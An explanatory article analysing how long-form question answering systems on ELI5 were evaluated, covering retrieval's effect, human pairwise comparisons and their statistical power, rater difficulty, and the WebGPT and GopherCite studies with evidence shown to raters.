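The generator is trained to predict the next word of the reference answer, so a passage helps only if it makes some of those words easier to predict. In the Reddit answers, only 28.8 percent of the nouns, names and numbers appeared in the retrieved passages but not in the question. With random Wikipedia passages, the figure was 15.1 percent. The retrieved passages therefore supplied about 14 more of every 100 such words than random ones did, and the generator had to find them among seven paragraphs. Krishna and colleagues suspected that this mismatch between the reference answers and the passages, called source-reference divergence, encouraged the generator to ignore the passages.

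The web documents of 2019 had a similar problem. Fan and colleagues tested a model that copied five sentences from the support document, and it scored 17.5 on ROUGE-L. A sequence-to-sequence model that saw only the question scored 22.7. Some of that gap comes from length and style, since ROUGE-L is unfair to systems that copy. But even a program that could see the reference answer rarely found its wording in the passages most similar to the question. Given 500 passages ranked by that similarity, the program took less than 9 percent of its sentences from the top 20, compared with the 4 percent expected if the ranking made no difference.

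Reading the documents raises scores much more on short-answer datasets than on ELI5. In Natural Questions, the reference answer is often a phrase that appears word for word in the right document, so a generator that copies the phrase gets full marks. This fits BART's results on KILT, where retrieval helped on Natural Questions but not on ELI5.

Answers that the system wrote from random passages shared more nouns, names and numbers with the retrieved passages (31.7 percent) than the Reddit answers did, although the generator had never received the retrieved passages. It seems to have learned the standard vocabulary of each topic in training, and Wikipedia uses much the same vocabulary. Divergence may be only part of the reason the generator ignored the documents, because it already had many of the words they could have supplied.

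Krishna and colleagues presented divergence between the Reddit reference answers and the retrieved documents as a possible cause, but did not test it separately. A test would need reference answers that people wrote from the documents, and a generator trained on them. If the generator's scores then fell when it received random passages, the Reddit references would be the likely cause.

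## What did people choose when they compared the answers?

Because ROUGE-L is a weak measure of quality, Krishna and colleagues also ran three sets of pairwise comparisons in 2021. They compared answers written from retrieved passages with answers written from random ones, the system's answers with human references, and answers sampled at $p = 0.6$ with answers sampled at $p = 0.9$.

### How the comparisons worked

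Twenty volunteers, most of them English-speaking graduate students in computer science, compared pairs of answers to the same question. The two answers appeared in random order so that a habit of picking the one on the left would not favour either system. For each pair, a volunteer chose the better answer or declared a tie on relevance (which one answers the question better), coherence (which one hangs together and repeats itself less) and factual correctness. An answer can be relevant but wrong, so the relevance votes don't fully measure overall quality.

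Krishna and colleagues told volunteers who had little time to put relevance first, so the comparisons produced 1,007 votes on relevance, 476 on coherence and 454 on correctness. The paper's main results table covers only relevance, and the coherence and correctness results are in an appendix.

The volunteers could use search engines, though the researchers suggested that they stick to Wikipedia. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* describes these raters as having no access to external information, which seems to be a mistake. It also reports that only one person rated each pair, so nobody can calculate how often these raters agreed.

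### Retrieved passages against random passages

| $p$ | Judged on | Retrieved better | Random better | Tie | Retrieved, share of decisive votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | relevance | 78 | 64 | 51 | 55 |
| 0.6 | coherence | 12 | 6 | 4 | 67 |
| 0.6 | correctness | 10 | 2 | 9 | 83 |
| 0.9 | relevance | 52 | 63 | 54 | 45 |
| 0.9 | coherence | 26 | 30 | 26 | 46 |
| 0.9 | correctness | 23 | 29 | 30 | 44 |

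In the relevance comparison at $p = 0.6$, answers from retrieved passages got 40 percent of the votes and answers from random passages got 33 percent. At $p = 0.9$, answers from random passages led by 37 percent to 31 percent. The remaining votes were ties.

A sign test is a simple way to check for a preference. It drops the ties and treats each remaining vote as a coin toss. If $a$ votes go one way and $b$ the other, fair coins would give $a$ an average of $(a+b)/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a+b}/2$. The distance from an even split, in standard deviations, is then

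$$z = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{a+b}}.$$

In one setting, retrieved passages got 78 votes and random ones got 64, which gives $z = 14/\sqrt{142} \approx 1.2$. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. In the other setting, retrieved passages got 52 votes and random ones got 63, so $z$ is about $-1.0$. Neither result reaches the 1.96 in either direction that researchers usually want, which chance produces only 5 percent of the time. The two settings together gave 130 votes for retrieved passages and 127 for random ones.

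The volunteers showed no detectable preference, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of answer were equally relevant. At $p = 0.6$, the 95 percent confidence interval for the retrieved passages' share of decisive votes runs from about 47 to 63 percent, which is consistent with either a modest benefit from retrieval or a slight harm.

### How small a difference the test could find

With 142 decisive votes, $z$ reaches 1.96 only if at least 83 of them go the same way, which is 58 percent. If people's true preference were 58 to 42, about half of all experiments of this size would miss it. To find a difference in four experiments out of five, the true share has to be about

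$$0.5 + \frac{1.96 + 0.84}{2\sqrt{142}} \approx 0.62,$$

where 0.84 is the extra margin needed for an 80 percent chance of success. A preference of 62 to 38 would be quite strong for two versions of the same system.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule for planning such tests. If the true share differs from one half by $\delta$, a test needs about $2.63/\delta^2$ decisive votes to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. The observed share of 55 percent gives a $\delta$ of about 0.05, which would require roughly 1,050 votes, more than seven times as many as the volunteers cast. This figure is only a rough guide because the observed share is a noisy estimate of the true one.

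Small margins are still a problem for much larger evaluations. Lee examined pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. In 17.6 percent of these pairs, the split was 60 to 40 or closer. He warns that an inconclusive result often means too few votes and shouldn't count as evidence that two models are equally good.

These calculations assume independent votes, so they probably overstate the precision in 2021. The votes came from 20 people, and votes by one person, or on one question, tend to resemble each other. Survey researchers often correct for this by dividing the number of votes by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of votes per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. The 142 decisive votes come to about seven per volunteer. If $\rho$ were 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 89 independent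 votes, and the test could reliably detect only splits of about 65 to 35 or wider. Nobody has reported $\rho$ for these raters, so 0.1 is an illustration.

Counting ties differently doesn't help the test either. According to Lee, dropping them is the most favourable treatment, because a tie doesn't show which side is better. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side would lower the 55 percent to just under 54.

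### The few votes on correctness

Arguably the most important question is whether retrieved passages made the answers more accurate, but the volunteers cast very few votes on it. At $p = 0.6$ there were 21 votes, of which 10 favoured retrieved passages, 2 favoured random ones and 9 were ties. If the 12 votes that weren't ties had been coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4 percent of the time, so this result on its own would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

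The 10 to 2 result in favour of retrieved passages is too weak to rely on. Krishna and colleagues flagged comparisons with fewer than 50 votes as too small to support meaningful conclusions. With 15 comparisons in the study, one result at the 4 percent level by chance is also not surprising. At $p = 0.9$, which had 82 votes, the split was 23 to 29 in favour of random passages. The two settings combined give 33 to 31 in favour of retrieved passages.

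Roy wrote in his post that random documents do "not measurably impact" factual correctness, and the paper makes the same claim. This is true as stated, but the measurement was coarse. With 52 decisive votes at $p = 0.9$, the comparison could reliably detect only a preference of about 69 to 31 or stronger. It could easily have missed the effect of passages that corrected an error in one answer out of ten.

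### The system against human references

For these comparisons, Krishna and colleagues set the system's answer, written from retrieved passages, against the longest human reference for the same question.

| $p$ | Judged on | System better | Reference better | Tie | Reference, share of decisive votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | relevance | 29 | 138 | 36 | 83 |
| 0.6 | coherence | 8 | 77 | 23 | 91 |
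| 0.6 | correctness | 2 | 65 | 19 | 97 |
| 0.9 | relevance | 49 | 203 | 31 | 81 |
| 0.9 | coherence | 14 | 65 | 27 | 82 |
| 0.9 | correctness | 6 | 78 | 24 | 93 |

When people compared answers for relevance at $p = 0.6$, they chose the reference in 68 percent of all votes and the system's answer in 14 percent. At $p = 0.9$, they chose the reference in 72 percent and the system's answer in 17 percent. The $z$ values are 8.4 and 9.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain these gaps, even after a generous allowance for repeated raters. ROUGE-L had ranked the system's answers above the references.

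The references won almost as often as the Reddit answers had in Fan and colleagues' 2019 evaluations. The raters and instructions differed, so we can't tell from the two studies exactly how much the systems had improved. But the leaderboard's new top system was clearly still much worse than a good Reddit answer.

The references were the longest answers available, which may have helped them a little with the volunteers, but length can't account for most of their lead. Xu, Song and colleagues released the 2021 votes in *lfqa_eval* and used the decisive ones, which exclude ties, to test automatic scores. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* reports that always picking the human answer matches the volunteers in 81 percent of the 419 decisive relevance votes between a reference and the system. Always picking the longer answer matches them in only 61 percent.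 In the 370 decisive votes between two system answers, the longer one won 48 percent of the time.

In the same analysis, ROUGE gave the higher score to the answer the volunteers preferred in 43 percent of the comparisons between a reference answer and the system's answer, below the 50 percent expected by chance.

The votes on correctness are the most lopsided, at 65 to 2 and 78 to 6, but they are hard to interpret because the question in the results table is which answer is "more factually correct + sensical". A rambling answer can lose for not making sense, even if nobody checks its facts. The system's answers did ramble. One, about why most boats are white, includes the claim that many boats have an "air-breathing function" and immediately repeats a statement that there are other reasons but "those are the ones I know of".

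### Two settings of the same system

The volunteers also compared answers generated at $p = 0.6$ and $p = 0.9$, both with retrieved passages. On coherence, they preferred the more varied text at $p = 0.9$ by 79 votes to 42, with 37 ties ($z = 3.4$). A group of this size could therefore detect a difference between two versions of one system, at least when it was in how the text read.

On relevance, the volunteers leaned towards $p = 0.6$ by 65 votes to 48, with 46 ties. Krishna and colleagues concluded that the lower setting gives more relevant answers, but $z$ is only 1.6, so this is only a plausible guess. On correctness, $p = 0.6$ got 47 votes and $p = 0.9$ got 58, with 52 ties and $z$ about 1.1. The setting with the higher ROUGE-L was therefore clearly worse on coherence and not clearly better on anything else.

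### What an even split can mean

The even split between retrieved and random passages may mean that the answers were about equally good. Or the answers from retrieved passages may have been better in ways the volunteers couldn't see, for instance because more of their claims were true.

The word-overlap checks favour equal quality, because the passages barely changed the answers' vocabulary and so had little opportunity to improve their content. But the votes themselves fit either explanation. Suppose that the answer from retrieved passages was truly better in 70 percent of the pairs, and that a volunteer could recognise the better answer only a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise. The expected share of votes for retrieved passages is then

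$$0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.50 = 0.55,$$

or 78 of 142 votes, which is what happened. Volunteers with perfect judgment would give the same result if the retrieved passages had helped in only 55 percent of the pairs. And so, quite often, would volunteers choosing between answers of exactly equal quality.

The comparison with human references limits how much guessing there could have been. If volunteers had recognised the better answer only a quarter of the time there too, the references could have won at most 62.5 percent of the decisive votes, even if every reference was better. The references won 83 percent at $p = 0.6$, so volunteers must have recognised the better answer in at least 65 percent of those pairs. This means they were paying attention and could see a large gap in quality.

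That ability may not help with the control, though. Several volunteers said in interviews that one of the two answers would eventually drift off-topic. Drift is a surface feature, meaning that a rater can judge it without knowing the subject. Repetition is another, and it probably explains the clear vote for $p = 0.9$ on coherence. Two answers from the same generator at the same setting drift and repeat themselves about equally, so any remaining difference is likely to be in the facts. Only a rater who knows what a Faraday cage does can recognize that recommending one is better advice than a vague remark about shielding.

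A second rater for each pair would have helped somewhat. If the two raters usually picked the same answer while the totals stayed even, the answers must have differed visibly, with each kind winning on some questions. If they agreed no more often than chance, they were probably guessing, and only someone who knew the right answers could tell whether one kind was more accurate.

The ties are ambiguous too. Volunteers chose "Tie" when they could not decide. They did so in 26 to 32 percent of the relevance votes comparing answers generated with retrieved and random passages, and in 37 to 43 percent of the correctness votes. A tie could mean that both answers were excellent, that both were terrible, or that the rater didn't understand either. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, noting that pairwise comparisons do not measure how good either answer is.

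Some later evaluations split the tie into separate options. The raters for *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual language model, could choose "Both good" or "Both bad". Of the votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analysed, 17.0 percent were "both are bad" and 18.7 percent were ties, so raters called both answers bad in nearly half of the votes without a winner. Neither set of options lets raters say that they don't know enough about the subject to judge.

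## Why did raters find the answers hard to judge?

After the comparisons, Krishna and colleagues interviewed some of the volunteers. Most had enjoyed the questions and answers but had often been unfamiliar with the topics. ELI5 covers history, politics, biology and much else, and most of the twenty volunteers were graduate students in computer science. Although the volunteers were free to look things up, those interviewed said that people with training in the question's field would be better judges of correctness.

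Raters' unfamiliarity with a topic affects some of their votes more than others. The forum's answers are meant for people who don't know the subject, so a computer scientist can fairly judge whether an explanation of a volcano is easy to follow, but is less able to judge whether it is true.

The volunteers also complained about length. They took about two minutes per pair on average, and many pairs needed careful thought. Two answers of the system's usual length come to as many as 370 words, which take about a minute and a half to read at an ordinary 240 words a minute. That leaves half a minute for rereading, searching and deciding, so the volunteers can't have checked many facts. The experts in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* spent 15 to 30 minutes per question, though they also had to explain each choice in writing.

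The answers that were hardest to judge were partly correct but contradicted or repeated themselves, as the system's answers often did. One system answer about what fire is first calls oxygen the fuel and later says the fuels are carbon and hydrogen. The second statement is right, because a fuel burns by reacting with oxygen. A rater has to notice the contradiction, know which statement to believe, and decide how much credit the answer deserves. The volunteers had to pick the answer that was "more factually correct", which left them to decide whether a true passage makes up for a false one.

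### Checking one answer

Another question is what causes the trail behind jets at high altitude. The system's answer, about 200 words long, is mostly wrong, but it uses the right vocabulary, including "contrail" and "cumulonimbus".

| In the system's answer | What is true | What a rater needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The moving jet changes the air pressure, which cools the air until water condenses | Pressure drops around the wings can do this, mostly in humid air at low altitude. The long trails at cruising height come mainly from water vapour in the engine exhaust, which freezes | An article on contrails and enough time to separate the two causes |
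| The droplets are much bigger than those in clouds | The trail is mostly ice crystals, which start out smaller than typical cloud droplets | Some cloud physics, or a longer search |
| Vapour cooled by the air above it forms a cumulonimbus cloud | Cumulonimbus clouds are storm clouds that grow from warm, moist air rising from below | The meaning of the word |
| The clouds are larger than the droplets in the clouds | The comparison makes no sense | Careful reading |
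| No mention of engines or exhaust | The main cause is missing | The right answer |

The claim about air pressure is probably the most likely to mislead a rater, because a quick search would show that some trails really do form that way. The missing exhaust is also hard to catch, because a rater can't look up a statement that isn't there. If the other answer in the pair mentions exhaust, the difference might prompt a search. But when volunteers compared one answer written from retrieved passages with one written from random passages, both came from the same generator and could easily leave out the same thing.

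Looking up one detail can even make a wrong answer seem better. One question asked why the first second sometimes seems longer when people glance at a clock. The system correctly named the illusion, chronostasis, and a rater who searched for the word would find that it fits. But the system wrongly explained that the brain gets used to the second hand and ignores its first movement. The usual explanation is that the brain fills in the gap left by the eye's quick jump to the clock.

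Roy reprinted both answers in his post as samples of the system's output but did not mark the errors, so readers had the same problem as the volunteers.

### How strong is the evidence?

In their abstract, Krishna and colleagues wrote that the human evaluations used for other text-generation tasks are "unreliable" for long-form question answering. The direct support for this is the interviews, but they did not report how many people they interviewed or how many mentioned each difficulty. Unreliable human evaluation is the only one of the four main problems the paper identified that Roy left out of his list of "troubling trends".

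The volunteers could have found the answers hard to judge and still judged them well. The researchers had neither a second verdict on the same pairs of answers nor any pairs for which they already knew the better answer, so they couldn't show that the verdicts were unreliable.

At two minutes a pair, the 1,007 relevance votes took about 34 hours, so getting a second verdict on 200 of them would have added less than seven. Agreement wouldn't prove the verdicts right, though, because two volunteers could both believe the same wrong explanation, such as the air-pressure explanation of jet trails.

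The claim also fits poorly with the rest of the paper. Krishna and colleagues used these same votes as confirmation that retrieval made little difference, the conclusion that guessing by raters would undermine most.

*A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* groups these volunteers with crowdworkers, but the 2021 study used crowdworkers only to label paraphrases, and paid them 4 cents a pair. The paper also lists the volunteers' lack of outside information as a weakness, although they could use search engines.

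These raters had the whole of Wikipedia and still found correctness hard to judge. Thinking they had no sources would wrongly suggest that providing some would solve the problem. They were probably also more patient than people paid by the item. Krishna and colleagues thought that crowdworkers were unlikely to spend time reading and analysing long texts.

*WikiHowQA* (Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence. The paper introduced a benchmark of how-to questions from WikiHow and at first evaluated it in the usual way, by asking people to choose between a model's answer and the human reference. Raters preferred the simpler model's answers 48 percent of the time, even though these contained factual errors. In 2021, when raters had a preference on relevance, they chose the reference about four times out of five. The difference may be that the 2021 system obviously rambled,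 while the WikiHow raters had to choose between two well-written answers.

The researchers then measured how many errors people notice. They took 95 human-written answers, five from each of 19 topics, and planted mistakes in four of every five, with an average of 4.5 changes per answer. They changed numbers, so that onions cooked for 15 minutes instead of 5, and reversed instructions, such as telling a driver not to turn off the engine before opening the hood. They also replaced names and swapped words for their opposites. Crowdworkers read one answer at a time and highlighted the parts they found useful or misleading.

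Without any supporting text on the screen, the workers marked only 21 percent of the planted errors as misleading, or about one per altered answer. They raised only four false alarms in the whole trial. The 2021 study lacked a test like this, in which the researchers knew where the errors were.

The result doesn't transfer exactly to ELI5. How-to instructions differ from explanations, and Bolotova and colleagues acknowledged that planted errors don't fully match the ones that models make. The workers also had no specific instruction to look for mistakes, so they may have noticed some that they didn't think worth marking. Still, the volunteers of 2021 probably wouldn't have done much better at judging answers about jet trails in two minutes.

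### The crowd ratings of 2019

Fan and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to judge every item, so they could measure agreement, at least for fluency. They grouped the five-point ratings into positive, neutral and negative. By this measure, at least two of the three workers agreed almost 100 percent of the time, and all three agreed about 60 percent of the time for most systems.

The figure of almost 100 percent is less impressive than it sounds. If workers choose at random among three groups with shares $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the chance that all three choose differently is

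$$6\,p_1 p_2 p_3 \le \frac{6}{27} \approx 0.22,$$

so at least two of them would match at least 78 percent of the time by luck alone. The 60 percent for all three is better evidence. Luck would give 11 percent if the groups were equally common, and about 35 percent if 70 percent of the ratings were positive and the rest were evenly divided. The workers did agree, then, though far from perfectly. They agreed most, almost 80 percent of the time, about the language model, which wrote the least fluent answers.

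The average fluency scores also barely changed when Fan and colleagues repeated the test on three different days with the same 100 question-answer pairs. But fluency is a surface feature, and they reported no agreement figures for correctness.

To judge correctness, the workers saw a question and an answer but no documents. In one version of the task they could choose "I don't know", but did so only about 8 percent of the time. They seem unlikely to have known enough to judge the other 92 percent. Some may have looked things up, and others probably judged by how the answer sounded. The 2021 volunteers declared a tie in more than a third of their correctness votes on retrieved and random passages. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a high rate of definite answers doesn't show that raters know the subject.

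The models of 2019 could also sound like experts. One answer about why stomachs growl is confused about whether the muscles are contracting, but ends with "Source: I am a gastroenterologist". The model presumably learned this from Reddit, where such a line can be a good reason to believe someone.

Fan and colleagues then did 100 accuracy evaluations themselves, this time with the support documents. They judged 40 percent of the answers from the extractive system, which copies sentences from the documents, to be accurate, and described this as similar to the crowdworkers' result. They found only 19 percent of answers from the multi-task model, which writes its own sentences, fully accurate. The crowdworkers had rated the extractive system only slightly ahead, which suggests that they accepted many multi-task answers that the researchers rejected.

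The researchers explained that the multi-task model could answer the question and still include a false sentence, while the extractive system copied text that people had written. A false sentence in a relevant answer is easy to miss without the documents. The researchers may also simply have applied a stricter standard, and their sample was small.

In the pairwise comparisons, which were meant to take accuracy into account, crowdworkers preferred the multi-task model to the extractive system 57 percent of the time, although it had about half as many fully accurate answers. That choice is reasonable if they cared about relevance, because the researchers judged 84 percent of the multi-task answers relevant, against 68 percent of the extractive ones. But it means that people can prefer the less accurate system overall. Crowdworkers also preferred the Reddit answers to every model's at least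 85.5 percent of the time, but this result is hard to interpret too, since they had rated the Reddit answers the most fluent.

### What became of the advice

Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was difficult but necessary, and recommended simpler tasks. Their example was RoFT, a 2020 tool that reveals a machine's text one sentence at a time and scores the system by how many sentences readers mistake for a person's writing. They also suggested testing systems in real use, as in the Alexa Prize, a competition in which people talk to chatbots, and STORIUM, a storytelling platform where authors work with machine-written suggestions.

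Reading one sentence at a time should reduce the strain of a long answer, but RoFT measures whether text seems human, and the opening of the jet-trail answer would probably pass as human. RoFT also doesn't help much with contradictions, which a reader notices only by comparing sentences far apart. Real use shows whether people find an answer helpful, but people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are no better able than the volunteers to catch a false explanation.

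Bolotova and colleagues came closest to following the advice on simpler tasks. They cited the difficulties reported in 2021, and in their error-spotting test they showed workers one answer at a time and asked them to highlight errors instead of choosing between two long texts. In a second trial, workers could click on a sentence to see related passages. When they later compared systems, however, the researchers returned to pairwise comparisons and asked which answer was more useful. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* recommended using experts and judging qualities such as factuality and completeness separately. Its experts still gave one overall preference per pair, with a written justification.

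Five years after the original advice, a single choice between two answers remains common. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) combines 1.3 million human preferences on about 300,000 long-form questions from three existing collections. Most come from SHP-2, where preferences are based on votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, and no rater was asked to compare two answers. A comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. A smaller part comes from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions. This is close to the real-world testing that Krishna and colleagues had in mind.

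The third source is the collection that Xu and colleagues released, so it probably also includes the 2021 volunteers' votes. It has ratings of WebGPT as well, an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering. The WebGPT raters could mark an answer as "better" or "much better", but Xu and colleagues merged the two into a plain preference.

Jahan and colleagues scored answers on nine qualities, but they used automatic tools, and the human data still consist of one verdict per pair. On a sample of about 5,000 pairs, they trained a simple statistical model to predict the human choice from those scores. Coherence and completeness were the strongest predictors, and factuality had only a moderate influence. This may partly reflect errors in the automatic factuality score, but it would also make sense if raters found it easier to judge whether an answer is coherent than whether it is true.

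## Does showing raters the evidence make their judgments reliable?

The volunteers in 2021 could look things up, but they had to find a good source themselves and spent only about two minutes on each pair. Later that year, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) had the system find the sources instead. In *WebGPT*, they trained GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to answer ELI5 questions using a text-only web browser and to quote passages that supported its answers. Raters then had to judge only whether the passages supported a claim, not whether the claim was true.

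The model typed commands to search with Bing, open links, scroll, and quote from pages. The browser stored each quotation with the page's title and domain name. When the model stopped browsing, it received the question and its stored quotations and wrote an answer with numbered references. The researchers blocked Reddit and Quora so it couldn't copy answers from them.

### How the WebGPT raters worked

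OpenAI used 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree, and paid them by the hour. Each began with a paid trial of a few hours. The five most active contractors produced about half of the data, which included both ratings and demonstrations of how to answer questions with the browser. To compare two answers, a rater followed seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it made no sense or shouldn't get an answer.
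2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of the references that the answer relied on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its relevance and for how well the references supported it.
5. Do the same for the second answer.
6. Compare the two answers on unsupported information, irrelevant information, usefulness and coherence.
7. Give a final verdict on which answer was more useful overall.

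The final verdict had five options, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "Equally good" in the middle. Raters were to give the most weight to unsupported information, then whether the answer addressed the core question, then extra helpful information, then coherence and citation errors, and usually the least to irrelevant information. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Raters did not have to do their own research, which the team thought would be difficult and subjective.

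Raters took about ten minutes per comparison, five times as long as in Krishna and colleagues' study, and about 3,600 hours for all of the team's 21,500 comparisons. For most of the project, however, raters had to complete every step in only one task in ten, and the others required only the final verdict. The ten-minute average suggests that raters did much of the checking anyway, but it doesn't show how many verdicts were based on a claim-by-claim check.

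### From verdicts to a reward model

Nakano and colleagues used only the final verdicts for training and merged "much better" with "better". With about 16,000 comparisons, they trained a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer. It takes a question and an answer with its references, and outputs a single score $r$. For answers A and B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

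$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Training minimises the loss

$$L = -y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the rater chose A, 0 if the rater chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. If A scores one point higher than B, $p$ is about 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater chose A, 1.31 if the rater chose B, and 0.81 for a tie. A tie adds only 0.69 when the two scores are equal, so ties pull the scores together.

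The best WebGPT system wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest score. Raters preferred these answers to single answers from the same model 68 percent of the time.

### How often the raters agreed

The researchers rated about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Pairs of raters agreed 73 percent of the time, and raters agreed with researchers 74 percent of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other made a definite choice, it counted as half an agreement.

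Raters who chose at random would agree about half the time on this measure, so 73 percent is a little less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If every pair had one better answer and raters made mistakes independently, each rater would have picked the better answer about 84 percent of the time, since $0.84^2+0.16^2\approx0.73$. Their accuracy could be lower if they tend to make the same mistakes.

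Nakano and colleagues wrote that references improve agreement between raters, but they gave no figure for raters without references. Agreement can't be calculated from the 2021 study either, because it had only one rater per pair. Nakano and colleagues also found that raters had trouble spotting subtle hallucinations, which are false statements that look plausible. They therefore did not directly test whether WebGPT made fewer of them than GPT-3 on ELI5.

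### WebGPT against people

In one evaluation, raters followed the procedure above to compare WebGPT's answers with answers that contractors had written using the same browser. Both sets of answers had references. The raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56 percent of the time, with ties counted as half a vote for each side. The comparison is fairly even-handed, but the reward model had learned to pick answers that raters would like under these same instructions. The preference is evidence that WebGPT's answers were more accurate only to the extent that the raters could judge accuracy.

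The other evaluation compared WebGPT with the top Reddit answers, and raters preferred WebGPT 69 percent of the time. Reddit answers rarely cite sources, so the researchers removed all references from WebGPT's answers, which meant raters did not see its evidence. They also hired new contractors who had not seen the detailed instructions. These raters compared accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness, and the researchers told them to check doubtful claims with a search engine. Their situation was much like that of the 2021 volunteers, so this comparison provides little information about whether evidence helps raters.

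Removing the references made the comparison fairer, but WebGPT still wrote in a different style from Reddit users. Some Reddit answers also contained links that raters were told not to open, which could have counted against those answers. The researchers noted that many ELI5 questions get only a few low-effort answers. In their example, a randomly chosen test question asks why people consider certain words "bad". The top Reddit answer recommends a podcast about swearing and mentions that curse words and swear words are different things, while WebGPT's answer is a paragraph that addresses the question.

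Nakano and colleagues compared the 69 percent with 23 percent for Krishna and colleagues' system. The 23 percent matches the relevance votes at $p = 0.6$ if each tie counts as half. WebGPT was clearly much better, as expected of a model with about 360 times as many parameters. But the two studies used different raters and instructions, and Krishna and colleagues used the longest human reference, which was not always the top-voted one. Nakano and colleagues considered the comparison with answers from their own contractors more meaningful, partly because raters could check both answers against references.

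### GopherCite

A few months later, DeepMind researchers reduced the amount that a rater had to read. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter system that gives a short answer and a single word-for-word quotation. It sends the question to Google Search and drafts several answers from the pages it finds, and a reward model picks one.

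Raters made two yes-or-no judgments about each answer. An answer was "plausible" if it was a reasonable reply in conversation, and "supported" if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. One GopherCite answer was that strawberries have their seeds on the outside because they are the only fruit that does. The same claim appears on the quoted page, so the answer is supported, but it isn't plausible because it explains nothing.

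The raters were crowdworkers in the UK with a university degree and English as their first language, and they could use only the information on the screen. To choose the main group, the researchers had 100 workers rate 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 workers reached 85 percent agreement with them on support, plausibility and overall preference. Since these were short-answer questions shown with evidence, a quotation alone does not make most crowdworkers judge as the researchers do. Some of the disagreement may have been a matter of taste, because one of the judgments was which answer they preferred.

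The researchers also tested whether raters paid attention to the quotation, by showing them correct answers from the Natural Questions dataset with different evidence. When the evidence was the paragraph that the dataset's annotators chose, raters judged 83.5 percent of the answers both plausible and supported. This fell to 19.1 percent when the evidence was the first sentence of the same Wikipedia article, and to 3.5 percent when it was a random sentence from the article. This is good evidence that raters can reject an irrelevant quotation, at least when the answer is a short phrase.

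For ELI5, the team recruited new raters outside the main group and excluded those who got more than one of four easy practice items wrong. Six people rated each answer, which passed if a majority found it both plausible and supported. A tie counted as a failure. GopherCite's answers passed on 66.9 percent of 121 questions, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 74 percent.

These questions were easier than those in a typical ELI5 sample because the researchers kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link and was neither very short nor very long. They acknowledged that this favoured well-posed questions that a web page was likely to answer.

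GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best answer got a low score from the reward model. When it attempted about 70 percent of the ELI5 questions, slightly more than 80 percent of its answers passed. That is about 68 passes in 85 attempts, compared with 81 in 121 when it answered everything, so only about 13 of the 36 answers it withheld would have passed. The reward model was fairly good at predicting which answers raters would reject. But it had learned from human ratings, so a high score meant that an answer was likely to convince a rater, not necessarily that it was true.

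### A comparison with references on both sides

Menick and colleagues also compared GopherCite with Reddit answers, this time with references on both sides. They combined each GopherCite answer and its quotation into one text and formatted the links in the Reddit answers the same way. Raters could judge a source by its title or address but were told not to visit it. They preferred GopherCite's answer 42.9 percent of the time, plus or minus 7.4 points, so the interval just includes an even split.

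| System | Compared with | What raters had | Preferred the system (%), ties counted as half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues' system | longest human reference | no references, search allowed | 23 |
| WebGPT | contractors using the same browser | references for both answers | 56 |
| WebGPT | top Reddit answer | references removed, search encouraged | 69 |
| GopherCite | top Reddit answer with a link | references for both answers, no search | 43 |

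The difference between 69 and 43 percent doesn't show that WebGPT was the better system. GopherCite's answers were shorter, and raters compared them only with Reddit answers that cited something, which were better than average. Menick and colleagues warned against comparing the two figures for similar reasons.

They also reported that raters often chose an answer for its structure rather than its content, even when both answers came with references. One rater found it hard to tell which answer was more credible when both gave much the same information.

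### Supported but false

Raters who see the evidence can still approve a false answer, because the source may be wrong or they may take it too literally. Menick and colleagues tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Raters who saw GopherCite's answers with the quotations judged 59.3 percent plausible and supported. In a separate test, raters saw the answers without quotations, next to a list of trusted correct and incorrect answers, and judged only 22.4 percent truthful. So at least 36.9 percent of the answers were judged plausible and supported in the first test but not truthful in the second.

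GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, quoting a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these claims weren't literally true. The researchers thought that better instructions and more examples of this kind would help, but they also identified a deeper problem. A system that has to quote something can't easily give the right answer if nobody has written a web page denying that Red Bull makes people grow wings.

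TruthfulQA is deliberately hard, so the share of supported but false answers is probably much smaller on ELI5, but such answers do occur there. One of OpenAI's contractors, answering the question about "bad" words, wrote that a racist insult goes back "hundreds of centuries", which would be at least 20,000 years. The contractor quoted a Dictionary.com page that contains the same mistake. A rater who trusted the page and followed the rule on support would have to accept the claim.

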